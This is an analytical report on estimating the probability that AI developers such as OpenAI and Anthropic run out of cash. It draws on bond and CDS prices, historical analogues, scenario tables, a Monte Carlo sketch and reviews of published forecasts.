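The result usually overstates the real chance of default, because lenders want more than compensation for their average loss. They want extra yield because defaults tend to cluster in slumps, when they are also losing money elsewhere, and because some bonds are hard to sell quickly. For bonds near the border between investment grade and junk, prices have historically implied at least twice the default rate that followed, so halving the result is a reasonable first correction.

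The premium on a credit default swap (CDS) gives the extra yield directly. A CDS is insurance on a company's debt, and the buyer pays a yearly premium quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high* puts the premium for Oracle, OpenAI's main supplier of computing capacity, at a record 385 basis points on 4 December. The extra yield on Oracle's bonds was similar. Its 2036 bond yielded 8.91% that day, about 3.9 percentage points more than the ten-year American government bond had yielded two days earlier, according to *Oracle Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.

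A second aktiencheck article that week, also titled *Oracle Anleihen*, gives late-November figures for SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, and for CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers. The table assumes a 60% loss in default and does not correct for overstatement.

| Debt | Extra yield (points) | Implied chance of default per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-backed junior debt, when issued | 2.75 | 5% | 13% |
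| Anthropic-backed junior debt, November | about 5 | 8% | 23% |
| Oracle, CDS | 3.85 | 6% | 18% |
| SoftBank, CDS | 5.0 | 8% | 23% |
| CoreWeave, bonds due 2031 | about 12 | 20% | 49% |

The first Anthropic row comes from the Big Sky deal, in which about $4.4 billion of junior debt (repaid only after the other lenders) had no guarantee from Broadcom. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this debt paid about 8.5%, while the guaranteed part paid 5.75%. The 2.75-point gap therefore measures how much riskier lenders thought Anthropic was than Broadcom. The second row compares a later yield of just over 10% with government bond yields, so part of the increase in the gap comes from the change of benchmark.

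Neither Anthropic figure should be used directly in a forecast for 2027. A yield averages the risk over the life of the debt, and the formula spreads it evenly across the years. Anthropic has enough cash to get through even a year's delay in demand, so most of its risk falls later, when its compute bills are larger. Junior lenders also tend to lose more than 60% in a default, so the table probably overstates the chance of default. KBRA, a smaller ratings agency, rated the debt BB+, and companies with double-B ratings have historically defaulted at roughly 1% a year. But KBRA did not have figures for Anthropic's free cash flow, so its rating is weak evidence too.

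Oracle's price is only indirect evidence about OpenAI. Oracle has $167 billion of its own debt and leases, and it could get into trouble even if OpenAI did well. Suppose Oracle's chance of default would be 2% a year without an OpenAI failure. Its overall chance in the table is 6.4% before rounding. If an OpenAI failure would make Oracle default half the time, OpenAI's own chance of failure would have to be about 9% a year to explain the price. That figure would be 6% if Oracle would default three times in four, and 19% if one time in four. Halving these figures to correct for overstatement gives a range of 3% to 10%.

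The direction of the price is more informative than its level. Oracle's CDS premium rose 21 basis points and its shares fell 7.8% the day after the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed a revenue target. A forecaster can treat a jump like that as a reason to revisit the estimate for OpenAI, unless Oracle published bad news of its own that day.

### Options and prediction markets

Options on Anthropic's shares began trading on 23 November, and their prices implied moves of about 6% a day, according to CNA's *Anthropic options post solid debut, trailing SpaceX record*. If that continued for 21 trading days, the typical move over the month would be about 27% up or down (6% times the square root of 21). This estimate helps in judging what a new share sale might raise, but it is little help in predicting default, since a company worth more than $1 trillion can lose half its value and still pay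 its bills.

Put options with a very low strike price are more useful. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike. Suppose a one-year put with a strike of $10 costs 30 cents. It would pay $10 if the shares became worthless, so its price implies that the chance of this is at most about 3%. The real chance should be lower, because the put would also pay something if the shares fell to $5 and the company survived.

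A prediction market contract that pays $1 if OpenAI files for bankruptcy by 2028 should cost about as many cents as the percentage chance, but these markets are least accurate for small probabilities. To bet against bankruptcy at 4 cents, a trader has to lock up 96 cents for two years to earn 4. Government bonds paying 5% would earn almost 10 cents on the same money. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, few people will correct a price that is too high. Prices below about 10 cents on a contract this long are therefore close to useless as forecasts.

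### Comparison groups from history

Past failures of other companies provide a starting point that doesn't depend on today's mood, but no group resembles AI developers closely.

The telecoms companies of around 2000 look most similar to today's AI developers. They built networks far ahead of demand, and equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment, much as Nvidia and Broadcom now guarantee loans to companies that buy their hardware and rent it to AI developers. The undersea cable company Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July. But the telecoms companies had borrowed heavily and owed regular interest, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares. Compute commitments may work like debt, which would make the comparison stronger from 2028 onwards. WorldCom also hid billions of dollars of costs,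 so its failure is a poor guide to what happens to companies that overbuild honestly.

Many companies can fail in an industry even when everyone ends up using its product. After the financial panic of 1893, courts appointed managers to run about a quarter of America's railway mileage. Railways often faced little competition on their routes, though, and their track lasted for decades, whereas an AI developer's chips lose much of their value within a few years and a rival's new model can take the developer's customers within months.

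Start-up failure rates are the least suitable comparison. About half of new American businesses close within five years, or about 13% a year, but most of them are small firms that never had outside investors. The risk of closing also falls as a business ages, and OpenAI turns eleven this month.

The largest stock market listings are a better match for Anthropic's size. The financial company Truist studied 32 of them and found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). That is a good reason to expect a second Anthropic share sale to raise less than today's price suggests, but the finding doesn't measure how often companies fail. Facebook's shares lost more than half their value within four months of its 2012 listing, and the company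 never came close to running out of money.

A plausible range runs from the double-B record of 1% a year to the start-up rate of 13%. For OpenAI, Oracle's prices suggest 3% to 10%, and the lower half of that seems more likely while OpenAI has more than two years of cash. For Anthropic, 1% a year is reasonable through 2028 unless it signs much larger compute contracts.

### What happens when a funding round fails

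Most failed rounds don't end in bankruptcy. A company usually accepts a lower valuation first, as OpenAI has done. Employees' shares then lose value on paper, which makes staff harder to keep, and existing investors own less of the company. A developer that accepts a lower valuation still counts as "dependent".

The developer's next step is to cancel or delay computing capacity. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and a supplier such as Oracle might prefer a smaller contract to an unpaid one. This keeps the developer in business, but its researchers and customers have to compete for fewer chips.

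A developer could also merge with a company that can raise money for it, as xAI did with SpaceX. A hostile takeover of Anthropic is close to impossible because its founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). A friendly buyer might want only part of the company, as when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI developer, in 2024 without buying the business.

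A company that runs out of cash usually restructures under court supervision, which American law calls Chapter 11. The company keeps operating while the court stops creditors from collecting. It can cancel many of its contracts, leaving the suppliers to claim damages alongside other unsecured creditors. This could remove most of the burden for a developer whose main problem is payments for future compute, though Anthropic's guaranteed chip leases would be harder to shed. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 under the name MCI, with far less debt, and Verizon later bought it.

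In a liquidation, the company closes and sells its assets. This seems unlikely for OpenAI or Anthropic because their models, staff and customers would be worth much more to a buyer together than apart. But it would be the most dangerous outcome, since somebody would have to decide who gets the models and who pays to guard them in the meantime.

A government might step in first, with loans, guaranteed purchases or a stake like the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the United States took in 2025. Developers can't count on this. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee for chip financing but soon withdrew the idea, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout for AI. National security concerns could quickly change that position. A state loan is new capital, so a rescued developer would count as "dependent", not "out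 of cash", even if the government then decided which of its research continued.

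## Turning the projections into a probability of running out of cash

A forecaster with a range for revenue, a schedule of compute bills and a rough chance of raising new capital must then combine them into P(out), the chance that the developer can't make its payments by the chosen date. *Damodaran on Valuation* (Damodaran, 2006) describes three ways to handle uncertain cash flows. An analyst can use one expected figure, work through several scenarios, or give every input a probability distribution (the values it might take and how likely each one is) and run a simulation.

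They are easiest to compare on an invented developer that has $50 billion in cash and $35 billion in revenue this year, and will spend $135 billion next year. Its revenue may triple, double or grow by 30%. If it needs money, it will ask investors for $60 billion, and they are more likely to agree if revenue is growing fast. OpenAI also expects revenue of $35 billion this year, but it has much more cash, so the results below are not estimates for OpenAI.

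### One projection

The simplest method uses the most likely value for each input. In that projection, revenue doubles to $70 billion, the developer would end the year $15 billion short without new investment, and investors supply $60 billion, leaving it with $45 billion. This takes a few minutes and anyone can check it. But the answer depends on assuming that investors will pay, and the projection doesn't include the probability that they won't.

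Adding up the most likely values can also produce an unlikely total. GAO, the office that audits American government spending, gives an example in its guidance *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, which estimates the cost of 32 military drones. The most likely costs of the programme's parts add up to $2.47 billion, but in GAO's simulation the median total was $2.61 billion, and the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less was only about 15%. Most of the difference comes from software, which could cost $17 million more per aircraft than its most likely price but only $3 million less. A developer's compute bill is probably skewed the same way, because contracts set a minimum and short-term rentals can add a lot to it.

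A runway is also a single projection, and small changes to its assumptions matter. TS Imagine's *What If OpenAI Blew Up?* (2026), a paper by a company that sells risk-management software, gives OpenAI a runway of more than seven years in one place and five to six in another. Dividing the paper's cash figure of $150 billion by its burn figure of $27 billion a year gives 5.6 years. If burn grows by 15% a year, the default in TS Imagine's simulator, the cash lasts 4.3 years. Also leaving out $35 billion that Amazon promised conditionally cuts that to 3.5 years.

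A developer that orders compute to fit one projection could run out of cash if the projection is wrong. Dario Amodei said in February that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and its revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). He said that if Anthropic bought enough compute for tenfold growth, growing only fivefold or reaching tenfold a year late would be enough to ruin it.

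### Three scenarios with probabilities

Scenarios take longer, mainly because somebody has to defend the probabilities. For the invented developer they might look like this:

| Next year's revenue ($ billion) | Probability | Closing cash without new capital | Chance that investors supply 60 | Chance of this case happening and cash running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples to 105 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
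| Doubles to 70 | 0.45 | −15 | 0.80 | 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09 |
| Grows 30% to 45.5 | 0.25 | −39.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 |

The chance of running out of cash is 0.09 + 0.15, or 24%. The developer has enough cash without new capital 30% of the time, and in the remaining 46% it needs new capital and raises it.

A forecaster who treats funding as independent of revenue would use the average probability that investors agree, 74.5% (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40), in every row. The developer needs money in 70% of cases and fails to get it in 25.5% of those, which gives an 18% chance of running out of cash. The chance is higher when funding depends on revenue, even though the average is the same, because investors are then most willing to fund a developer that has tripled its revenue and doesn't need the money.

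OpenAI had difficulty raising money this autumn as AI shares fell and its own revenue stopped rising, which is a small example of this link. A forecaster who gives OpenAI the same chance of raising money in a good year and a bad one will underestimate its risk of running out of cash.

Deferring costs lowers the chance of running out of cash. If the developer can put off $20 billion of its bills until the following year, it ends the doubling case with $5 billion instead of a $15 billion shortfall. It then runs out only if revenue grows by 30% and investors refuse to provide more money, so the chance falls from 24% to 15%. Those 9 percentage points move from "out" to "dependent", because suppliers who wait for payment are in effect lending to the developer.

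The probability of running out of cash falls in steps as the deferral grows. Deferring $10 billion would not have changed the 24%, since the developer would still have been $5 billion short in the doubling case. Deferring $30 billion would have been no better than deferring $20 billion, while deferring $40 billion would have removed the risk for that year completely. The steps are partly a result of using only three scenarios. The doubling case stands in for every growth rate near 100%, including some at which the developer needs much less help. Once growth passes 143%, the developer needs no help.

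Scenarios also have to cover every possibility without overlapping, or their probabilities can't be added. TS Imagine lists five ways OpenAI could get into serious trouble, from a funding gap (14%) to costs that outgrow revenue (35%). The five figures add up to 104%. The paper says they overlap and are qualitative, so you can't derive an overall chance of failure from them.

### How the horizon changes the answer

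The 24% probability is for a full year. If the invented developer's costs are spread evenly, it doesn't run out of cash in the first six months in any scenario. In the slowest case, with $21 billion of revenue in the first half, it still has $3.5 billion left at the end of June.

Adding a second year takes a few more assumptions. Costs rise to $160 billion. Revenue grows by another 50% if it tripled or doubled in the first year and by another 30% if it grew slowly. Investors may supply another $60 billion, with the same chances as before. These developers survived the first year:

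| First year | Probability | Opening cash | Second-year revenue | Closing cash without new capital | Chance of this case happening and cash running out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue tripled | 0.30 | 20 | 157.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Revenue doubled, raised 60 | 0.36 | 45 | 105 | −10 | 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.07 |
| Revenue grew 30%, raised 60 | 0.10 | 20.5 | 59 | −80.5 | 0.10 |

The chance of running out within two years is therefore about 41%. The slow-growing developer is certain to run out in the second year, because even another $60 billion wouldn't cover its shortfall. Its managers would presumably cut spending before then. If they held costs to $120 billion, the shortfall would be about $40 billion, investors would cover it 40% of the time, and the chance of running out within two years would fall to 37%.

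The benefit of deferring bills can disappear over two years. A developer that doubled its revenue, got no new capital and put off $20 billion starts the second year with $5 billion in cash and $180 billion to pay. It ends up $70 billion short, more than investors would supply. If suppliers agree to wait only in the first year, the chance of running out of cash within two years is still 41%, because the deferral delays some failures by a year but prevents none.

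### The simulation, step by step

With three growth rates and a yes or no on funding, each quarter has six branches, and three years have about 2.2 billion paths, too many to work through by hand. A Monte Carlo simulation follows a few thousand of them, chosen at random in proportion to their probability. It also handles inputs that can take any value. According to AnalystNotes' *An overall assessment of probabilistic risk assessment approaches*, a study guide for financial analysts, scenarios suit risks with a few distinct outcomes and simulations suit continuous ones. A developer faces both kinds, since a stock market listing either happens or doesn't, while revenue can grow at any rate.

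The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Approaches* traces the use of simulation in investment analysis to a 1964 article by David Hertz in the Harvard Business Review. The chapter's advice on distributions, linked inputs and limits a company must not cross needs little adapting for an AI developer.

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain input. The chapter's example is a new Home Depot store, for which the retailer can look up the sales of hundreds of existing stores. A forecaster has no such record for an AI developer, so these distributions rest mostly on judgement. The familiar bell curve needs care for revenue growth, because it allows falls of more than 100%. Signed compute contracts need no distribution for the price, only for how late the capacity arrives.
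2. Link the inputs that move together. If revenue and funding both depend on demand for AI, the simulation should draw demand once and use it for both.
3. Step through the quarters, using the yearly cash equation with quarterly figures.
4. If cash falls below zero, let managers defer the bills that can wait, and add them to the next quarter's bills.
5. Test for new capital whenever cash gets low. Companies start raising money long before the last payday, so the test should begin when less than a year's burn is left.
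6. Count the runs in which cash is still below zero, and divide by the number of runs.

In pseudo-code:

```
failures = 0
repeat 10,000 times:
    cash = opening cash;  revenue = latest quarter's revenue
    overdue = 0;  market = random draw around 0
    for each quarter up to the question's date:
        market  = 0.8 × market + random draw around 0
        growth  = usual growth + effect of market + random draw around 0
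        revenue = revenue × exp(growth)
        bills   = compute contracts + other costs + overdue
        cash    = cash + revenue − bills
        overdue = 0
        if cash < 0:
            overdue = smaller of (−cash) and (bills that can wait)
            cash    = cash + overdue
        if cash < next year's expected burn:
            with probability p(market, growth): cash = cash + new capital
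        if cash < 0:
            failures = failures + 1;  stop this run
chance of running out = failures / 10,000
```

The variable "market" represents how well AI is doing as a business. It is high in a boom and low in a slump, and it affects both growth and the chance of raising money. The 0.8 is an invented figure that makes one bad quarter likely to be followed by another. The exponential function "exp" keeps revenue above zero however bad the draw.

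The funding probability p has to be quarterly. If investors have a 40% chance of agreeing to fund the developer over a year, the equivalent is about 12% a quarter. Using 40% in each of four quarters would raise the chance over the year to 87%. This mistake is easy to make when converting a yearly scenario model into a quarterly simulation, and it makes running out of cash look less likely than it is.

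Random error in the simulation is a minor problem. If a given set of assumptions implies a 24% probability of running out of cash, a simulation with 10,000 runs will almost always come within one percentage point of that. A bad assumption about funding can move the estimate much further, and more runs won't fix it. *Probabilistic Approaches* warns that simulations produce impressive output even when the inputs are random.

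TS Imagine's simulator for OpenAI also uses 10,000 runs, and it sensibly links revenue to burn, since more customers cost more to serve. But as the paper's appendix describes it, funding rounds arrive at random, at a rate that depends on the scenario the user has picked and not on revenue in that run. In the simulator, OpenAI is therefore as likely to raise money after its sales collapse as after they triple, which is the same error that turned 24% into 18%.

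Links between inputs can also lower the risk. *Probabilistic Approaches* uses the example of Boeing deciding whether to build a very large aircraft. Boeing would sell fewer if Airbus built a rival, but Airbus is more likely to do so when fast growth in Asian economies increases long-haul travel, and then there are more buyers for both. With the chapter's linked probabilities, Boeing has a 30% chance of selling fewer than the 115 aircraft it needs to break even. Treating Airbus's decision as independent of the market raises that estimate to 36%. Costs that fall in a slump, such as short-term compute or the fees paid to cloud partners, similarly reduce an AI developer's risk. A simulation that links revenue to funding but keeps these costs fixed will overstate the risk.

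### Ranking the assumptions

The usual way to find out which assumptions matter is to change one at a time and see how much the result changes. Nosbisch (2025) insists in *Implementing GAO Best Practices* that the range for each assumption should come from documented evidence, not an arbitrary plus or minus 10%. The ranges here are invented, like the rest of the case, but the arithmetic is the same with real ones. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others at their original values.

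| Assumption | Range tried | Chance of running out within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's costs ($ billion) | 110 to 160 | 15% to 36% |
| Chance of funding if revenue doubles | 1.00 to 0.60 | 15% to 33% |
| Capital that investors would supply ($ billion) | 90 to 30 | 24% to 34% |
| Chance of funding if revenue grows 30% | 0.60 to 0.20 | 19% to 29% |
| Probability of 30% growth instead of doubling | 0.15 to 0.35 | 20% to 28% |
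| Opening cash ($ billion) | 60 to 40 | 24% |

Costs have the largest effect on the estimated probability of running out of cash, so a forecaster with limited time should first improve the compute schedule. Investors' reaction to a doubling of revenue matters more than their reaction to a slump because a doubling is more likely.

The ranking of uncertainties depends on the question as well as the ranges. In their simulation of GPT-5's margins, Sevilla and colleagues found that one of the largest uncertainties was how to split staff pay between running the models and research. That split doesn't affect a cash forecast, because the developer pays the same salaries either way.

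This method can make an input look irrelevant if the range tested is too narrow. Opening cash appears not to matter because its range adds at most $10 billion. An extra $15 billion would have covered the shortfall in the doubling case and cut the chance of running out of cash to 15%.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses failures that need two things to go wrong. Raising the invented developer's costs from $135 billion to $150 billion leaves the chance of running out of cash at 24%, because $60 billion of new capital still covers every shortfall. Cutting the available capital to $45 billion also leaves it at 24%. If both happen, the overall chance rises to 34%, because a slow-growing developer would be $54.5 billion short and certain to run out. A table like the one above would rank both changes last, even though a developer that overspends is also likely to be able to raise less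 from investors.

One remedy is to change several assumptions together to fit a plausible scenario. In an AI slump, for example, revenue growth halves, investors offer half as much and customers demand discounts, all in the same year. Another is to look for what the failed runs have in common. In the original invented case, slow growth has a probability of only 25% but accounts for 0.15 of the 0.24 probability of failure, or nearly two-thirds. With this second method, the forecaster doesn't have to think of the dangerous combination in advance.

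### Common errors and how to spot them

Most bad estimates come from a few mistakes, and each leaves a trace that an outsider can look for.

- Using average growth only. The sign is an answer in the form of a date ("cash runs out in March 2029") with no probability attached. Averages also hide the order in which things happen. If the invented developer's revenue triples over two years at a steady rate, it is $24 billion short at the end of the first year. If revenue stays flat for a year and then triples, it is $50 billion short, and it has to ask for the money with no growth to show investors.
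- Losing a quarterly dip in a yearly total. Suppose revenue triples, but the year's bills come early, at $45 billion, $45 billion, $25 billion and $20 billion a quarter, while revenue arrives late, at $14 billion, $21 billion, $30 billion and $40 billion. The developer ends the year with $20 billion, as in the first scenario table, but it is $5 billion short at the end of June. It now needs investors in this case too, and the 5% chance that they refuse raises the overall chance of running out to 25.5%. The sign is a result that changes when someone reruns the model in quarters.
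- Assuming that investors will always pay. In a spreadsheet, the giveaway is a line for new capital that equals the shortfall every year. capefearadvisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, points out that the leading public valuation of SpaceX, by Damodaran, sets the probability of failure at zero. That may make little difference to what a share is worth, but in a cash forecast it settles the question before the work begins.
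- Treating inputs as independent. The sign is a total that looks more certain than the things it's made of. Koellner (2023), in *Spread Thin*, warns that splitting a cost into many small parts makes this worse. If ten equal costs each have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of 20% and vary independently, their total has one of only about 6%, because the errors mostly cancel. With a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, it is 12%, and if they all move together, it is 20%. Real costs often share a cause. Harris (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, gives the example of a tight budget that delays a whole project and so raises every cost in it. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* makes the same point about a contractor whose productivity affects several parts of a job.
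- Choosing ranges that are too narrow. GAO says that expert opinion has been shown to cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes. In TS Imagine's simulator, two standard deviations of revenue growth equal 40% of the expected rate, so if a user expects growth of 100%, about 95% of draws fall between 60% and 140%. That leaves out two of the invented developer's three scenarios. The sign is a record of actual results falling outside the range more often than they should.

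Anthropic's planning shows that a narrow range can be wrong in either direction. In a December 2025 interview reported in Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, Amodei said he didn't know whether 2026 revenue would be $20 billion or $50 billion. He said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it could be comfortable with even in the 10th-percentile case, which is worse than 90% of outcomes. He offered the figures as illustrations, not a formal range. Revenue for 2026 is now on course to pass the higher figure, and Anthropic has run short of compute rather than cash.

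Market prices are a useful last check. The 3% to 10% annual probability that Oracle's prices suggest for OpenAI comes to roughly 9% to 27% over three years. If a simulation gives OpenAI a 50% chance of running out of cash in that time, the forecaster should look for one of these errors before concluding that lenders have underestimated the risk.

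## How published forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of how much cash frontier AI developers will use, published by analysts, commentators and the developers, can now be checked against results. OpenAI has burned far more cash than almost anyone expected, including OpenAI, but it has not run out because investors also supplied more than the gloomier forecasters thought possible. Anthropic has done better than it planned.

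### HSBC's $207 billion gap

In November 2025, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would have to find another $207 billion by 2030 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *OpenAI won't make money by 2030*). They forecast the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its costs, including data centre rent, and subtracted the money it could already draw on.

The largest cost was rent for computing capacity, which HSBC estimated at $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030. New deals with Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($38 billion) had brought OpenAI's contracted capacity to 36 gigawatts, but HSBC expected only a third of that to be available by the end of the decade.

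HSBC's revenue forecast assumed that OpenAI would have three billion users by 2030 and that 10% of them would pay, up from 5% of 800 million. According to Maruccia's *OpenAI will burn hundreds of billions of dollars through 2030, says HSBC*, the bank expected OpenAI to take 56% of a $129 billion consumer market, or $72 billion, and 37% of a $386 billion business market, or $143 billion. HSBC left Google out of the consumer market, which is hard to defend. Two-thirds of the revenue would come from businesses, where each five percentage points of market share would be worth $19 billion a year.

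These assumptions were generous at the time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Just $200 Billion Away From Still Losing Money, HSBC Says* compares them with OpenAI's reported internal forecast for 2030 of 2.6 billion users, 8.5% of them paying, and about $200 billion in revenue. HSBC projected about $215 billion in revenue for that year.

Press accounts of the last step are confusing. Techzine lists $282 billion of free cash flow among the money OpenAI would have, along with $26 billion from Nvidia and the sale of AMD shares, $24 billion of unused loan and investment facilities, and $17.5 billion in cash. Subtracting all four from $792 billion leaves a gap of $442.5 billion, more than twice HSBC's $207 billion. The sum only works if the $282 billion is cash burn, which fits Lichtenberg's account. Subtracting the other three items from $282 billion leaves $214.5 billion, close to HSBC's figure. Forecasters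 who use figures from press reports can catch problems like this by redoing the sums.

HSBC also estimated what would shrink the gap. If 20% of users paid instead of 10%, OpenAI would earn another $194 billion, nearly enough to close it, provided the new subscribers cost little more to serve than they did as free users. Adding users would help much less, because each additional 500 million would bring in only about $36 billion. OpenAI would need about 2.9 billion more users, on top of the three billion HSBC already assumed. HSBC also suggested ending some data-centre leases early. Cutting the $792 billion bill by 26% would close the gap if OpenAI lost no revenue, which is unlikely because it needs the capacity to serve customers.

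A year later, HSBC's estimate of OpenAI's cash burn looks close to OpenAI's own. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes OpenAI's July 2026 presentation, which also projects $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure. But the two forecasts disagree widely about the business. OpenAI now expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, about 60% more than HSBC did, and $262 billion of other costs over the five years. Both are still forecasts, so their agreement on the burn doesn't confirm it.

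The share of users who pay, at least, is rising faster than HSBC assumed. OpenAI says it has 1.2 billion weekly users and almost 100 million paying ones, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026), an Israeli news report. That is about 8%, so in a year the share has risen more than halfway from 5% to 10%.

Between HSBC's estimate and early November 2026, OpenAI also raised $133 billion, with $122 billion in March and about $11 billion in its autumn round. That would cover nearly two-thirds of the gap. But $35 billion of Amazon's share of the March round depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), and HSBC's estimate already included some money from Nvidia. Excluding the conditional money and as much as $26 billion of double counting leaves $72 billion, a little over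 a third of the gap.

### Mallaby's 18-month bet

HSBC forecast how much capital OpenAI would need but gave no probability that the company would fail to raise it. Sebastian Mallaby wrote in a January 2026 New York Times essay, *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, "My bet is that over the next 18 months, OpenAI runs out of money." He expected Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company to absorb it.

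In his essay, Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared OpenAI's needs with the largest sums any company had raised, without using a model. Leaked projections had OpenAI burning more than $8 billion in 2025 and more than $40 billion in 2028, and it had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres. The largest private round was OpenAI's own, at $40 billion, and the next largest was $14 billion. The largest stock market listing had raised less than $30 billion. Mallaby concluded that OpenAI was unlikely to raise what it needed from the capital markets.

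Eleven weeks later, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of committed capital, three times the previous record. Anthropic's share sale in November raised almost as much. Mallaby was right to worry about the burn, which reached his forecast for 2028 two years early, but he was wrong about how much investors would provide. Past records are a poor guide to the most that investors will provide, because each new record exceeds all earlier ones.

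The bet runs until mid-July 2027, so it has not lost yet, but it very probably will. OpenAI should start 2027 with roughly $90 billion, and at its forecast burn of $40 billion a year it would have nearly $70 billion left when the bet expires. To run out by then, it would have to burn cash about four times as fast.

Mallaby also seems to have moved the date. Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, a page for a later interview, describes him as seeing "a real chance" that OpenAI runs out of money within the next 18 months. The wording is weaker and may be the programme's rather than his. But if the 18 months start again with every interview, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who uses one of these predictions should keep the original date and treat the new one as a separate forecast.

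The essay also doesn't define what would count as a correct forecast. If OpenAI sold itself to Microsoft in June 2027 with $70 billion in the bank, the outcome would match Mallaby's prediction about the buyer but not the one about cash.

### What TS Imagine's 14% rests on

In early 2026, a paper from TS Imagine, the risk-software company whose simulator is described in the last section, estimated a 22% chance of a funding gap at OpenAI within five years. The paper lowered that estimate to 14% when OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, the first version of the March round.

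The 14% works out at about 3% a year, which is believable because it is at the bottom of the 3% to 10% that Oracle's bond and insurance prices now imply for OpenAI. But the method behind it is weak. According to the paper's appendix, the gap now requires both that Amazon's conditional $35 billion doesn't arrive and that a shock to market confidence prevents another funding round. The appendix gives no probability for either. If each had an independent 37% chance, the result would be 14%, but they are unlikely to be independent, since a slump that scared off investors would also delay the stock market listing that could release Amazon's money.

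The 14% doesn't seem to come from the simulator either. At the simulator's baseline rate of 0.08 funding gaps a year, the chance of at least one gap in five years is 33%. A gap in the simulator needn't be fatal, so the 33% neither contradicts nor supports the 14%.

Some of the inputs are wrong. TS Imagine estimated OpenAI's annual burn at $27 billion by doubling its $13.5 billion net loss for the first half of 2025. But a net loss can include large non-cash charges, and OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in the whole of 2025, less than a third of the estimate. In 2026 it burned $45 billion, so the estimate was 40% too low for that year.

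The simulator also starts with $17.5 billion of cash by default, which is what OpenAI had before the new investment. According to the appendix, users should raise it themselves. At $27 billion a year, $17.5 billion lasts less than eight months, so users who keep the default will see a company close to collapse on a page that also lists $150 billion of cash.

TS Imagine has a commercial reason to make the risk look large, since the paper presents its interactive tools as prototypes of a product. But cutting the estimate from 22% to 14% went against that interest. A more serious problem is that the paper has no rule for updating its estimate. If one successful funding round lowers it by eight points, a later round that struggles to reach half its original target should raise it, and so should cash burn 80% above forecast, but the paper gives no way to calculate by how much.

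### OpenAI's own forecasts

OpenAI knows its contracts and hiring plans, so its own forecasts should be the best available. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three versions of these forecasts, which The Information obtained. The table adds the latest figures and a total for each version, with cash burn shown as negative.

| Free cash flow ($ billion) | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 | As of December 2026 |
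|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |
| Total, 2026 to 2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 | – |

In early 2025, OpenAI expected to bring in more cash than it spent over the five years to 2030. A year later it expected to burn $179 billion, and by May 2026 $305 billion. The July presentation lowered that to $278 billion, the only revision that improved the forecast.

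The forecast for 2030 hardly changed in the first three versions, while the forecasts for every earlier year got much worse. Company plans often follow this pattern because contracts and bills force managers to revise the near years but not the distant ones. A forecaster should give the last year of such a plan much less weight than the first.

OpenAI's revenue forecasts have a better record. The company took in $13.1 billion in 2025, $100 million more than planned, and has mostly raised its forecasts since.

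| Revenue forecast ($ billion) | Made in early 2026 | Made in July 2026 | Made in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| 2027 | 62 | – | 105 |
| 2030 | about 280 | 350 | – |

The burn grew anyway because OpenAI collected $5 billion more than it had planned but spent about $25 billion more. Cash spending for 2026, roughly estimated as revenue plus burn, rose from $55 billion in the early forecast to $80 billion in December.

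The Decoder reported that in 2025 people used ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services more than the company had expected, so it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. The cost of running its models quadrupled, and its adjusted gross margin fell to 33%, against a target of 46%. The shortfall was worth $1.7 billion.

The latest forecast for 2027 breaks the pattern, with OpenAI burning $17 billion less than it expected in early 2026. That nearly cancels this year's overrun, so the forecast for 2026 and 2027 combined has risen from $82 billion to $85 billion. This is also why the date when OpenAI is expected to run out of money has stayed about the same. CNA, citing the Financial Times, reported in September that OpenAI would exhaust the cash it raised in March by 2028. On the December figures, OpenAI would have about $50 billion left at the end of 2027, which would last seven months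 if it then burned the $85 billion it once forecast for 2028.

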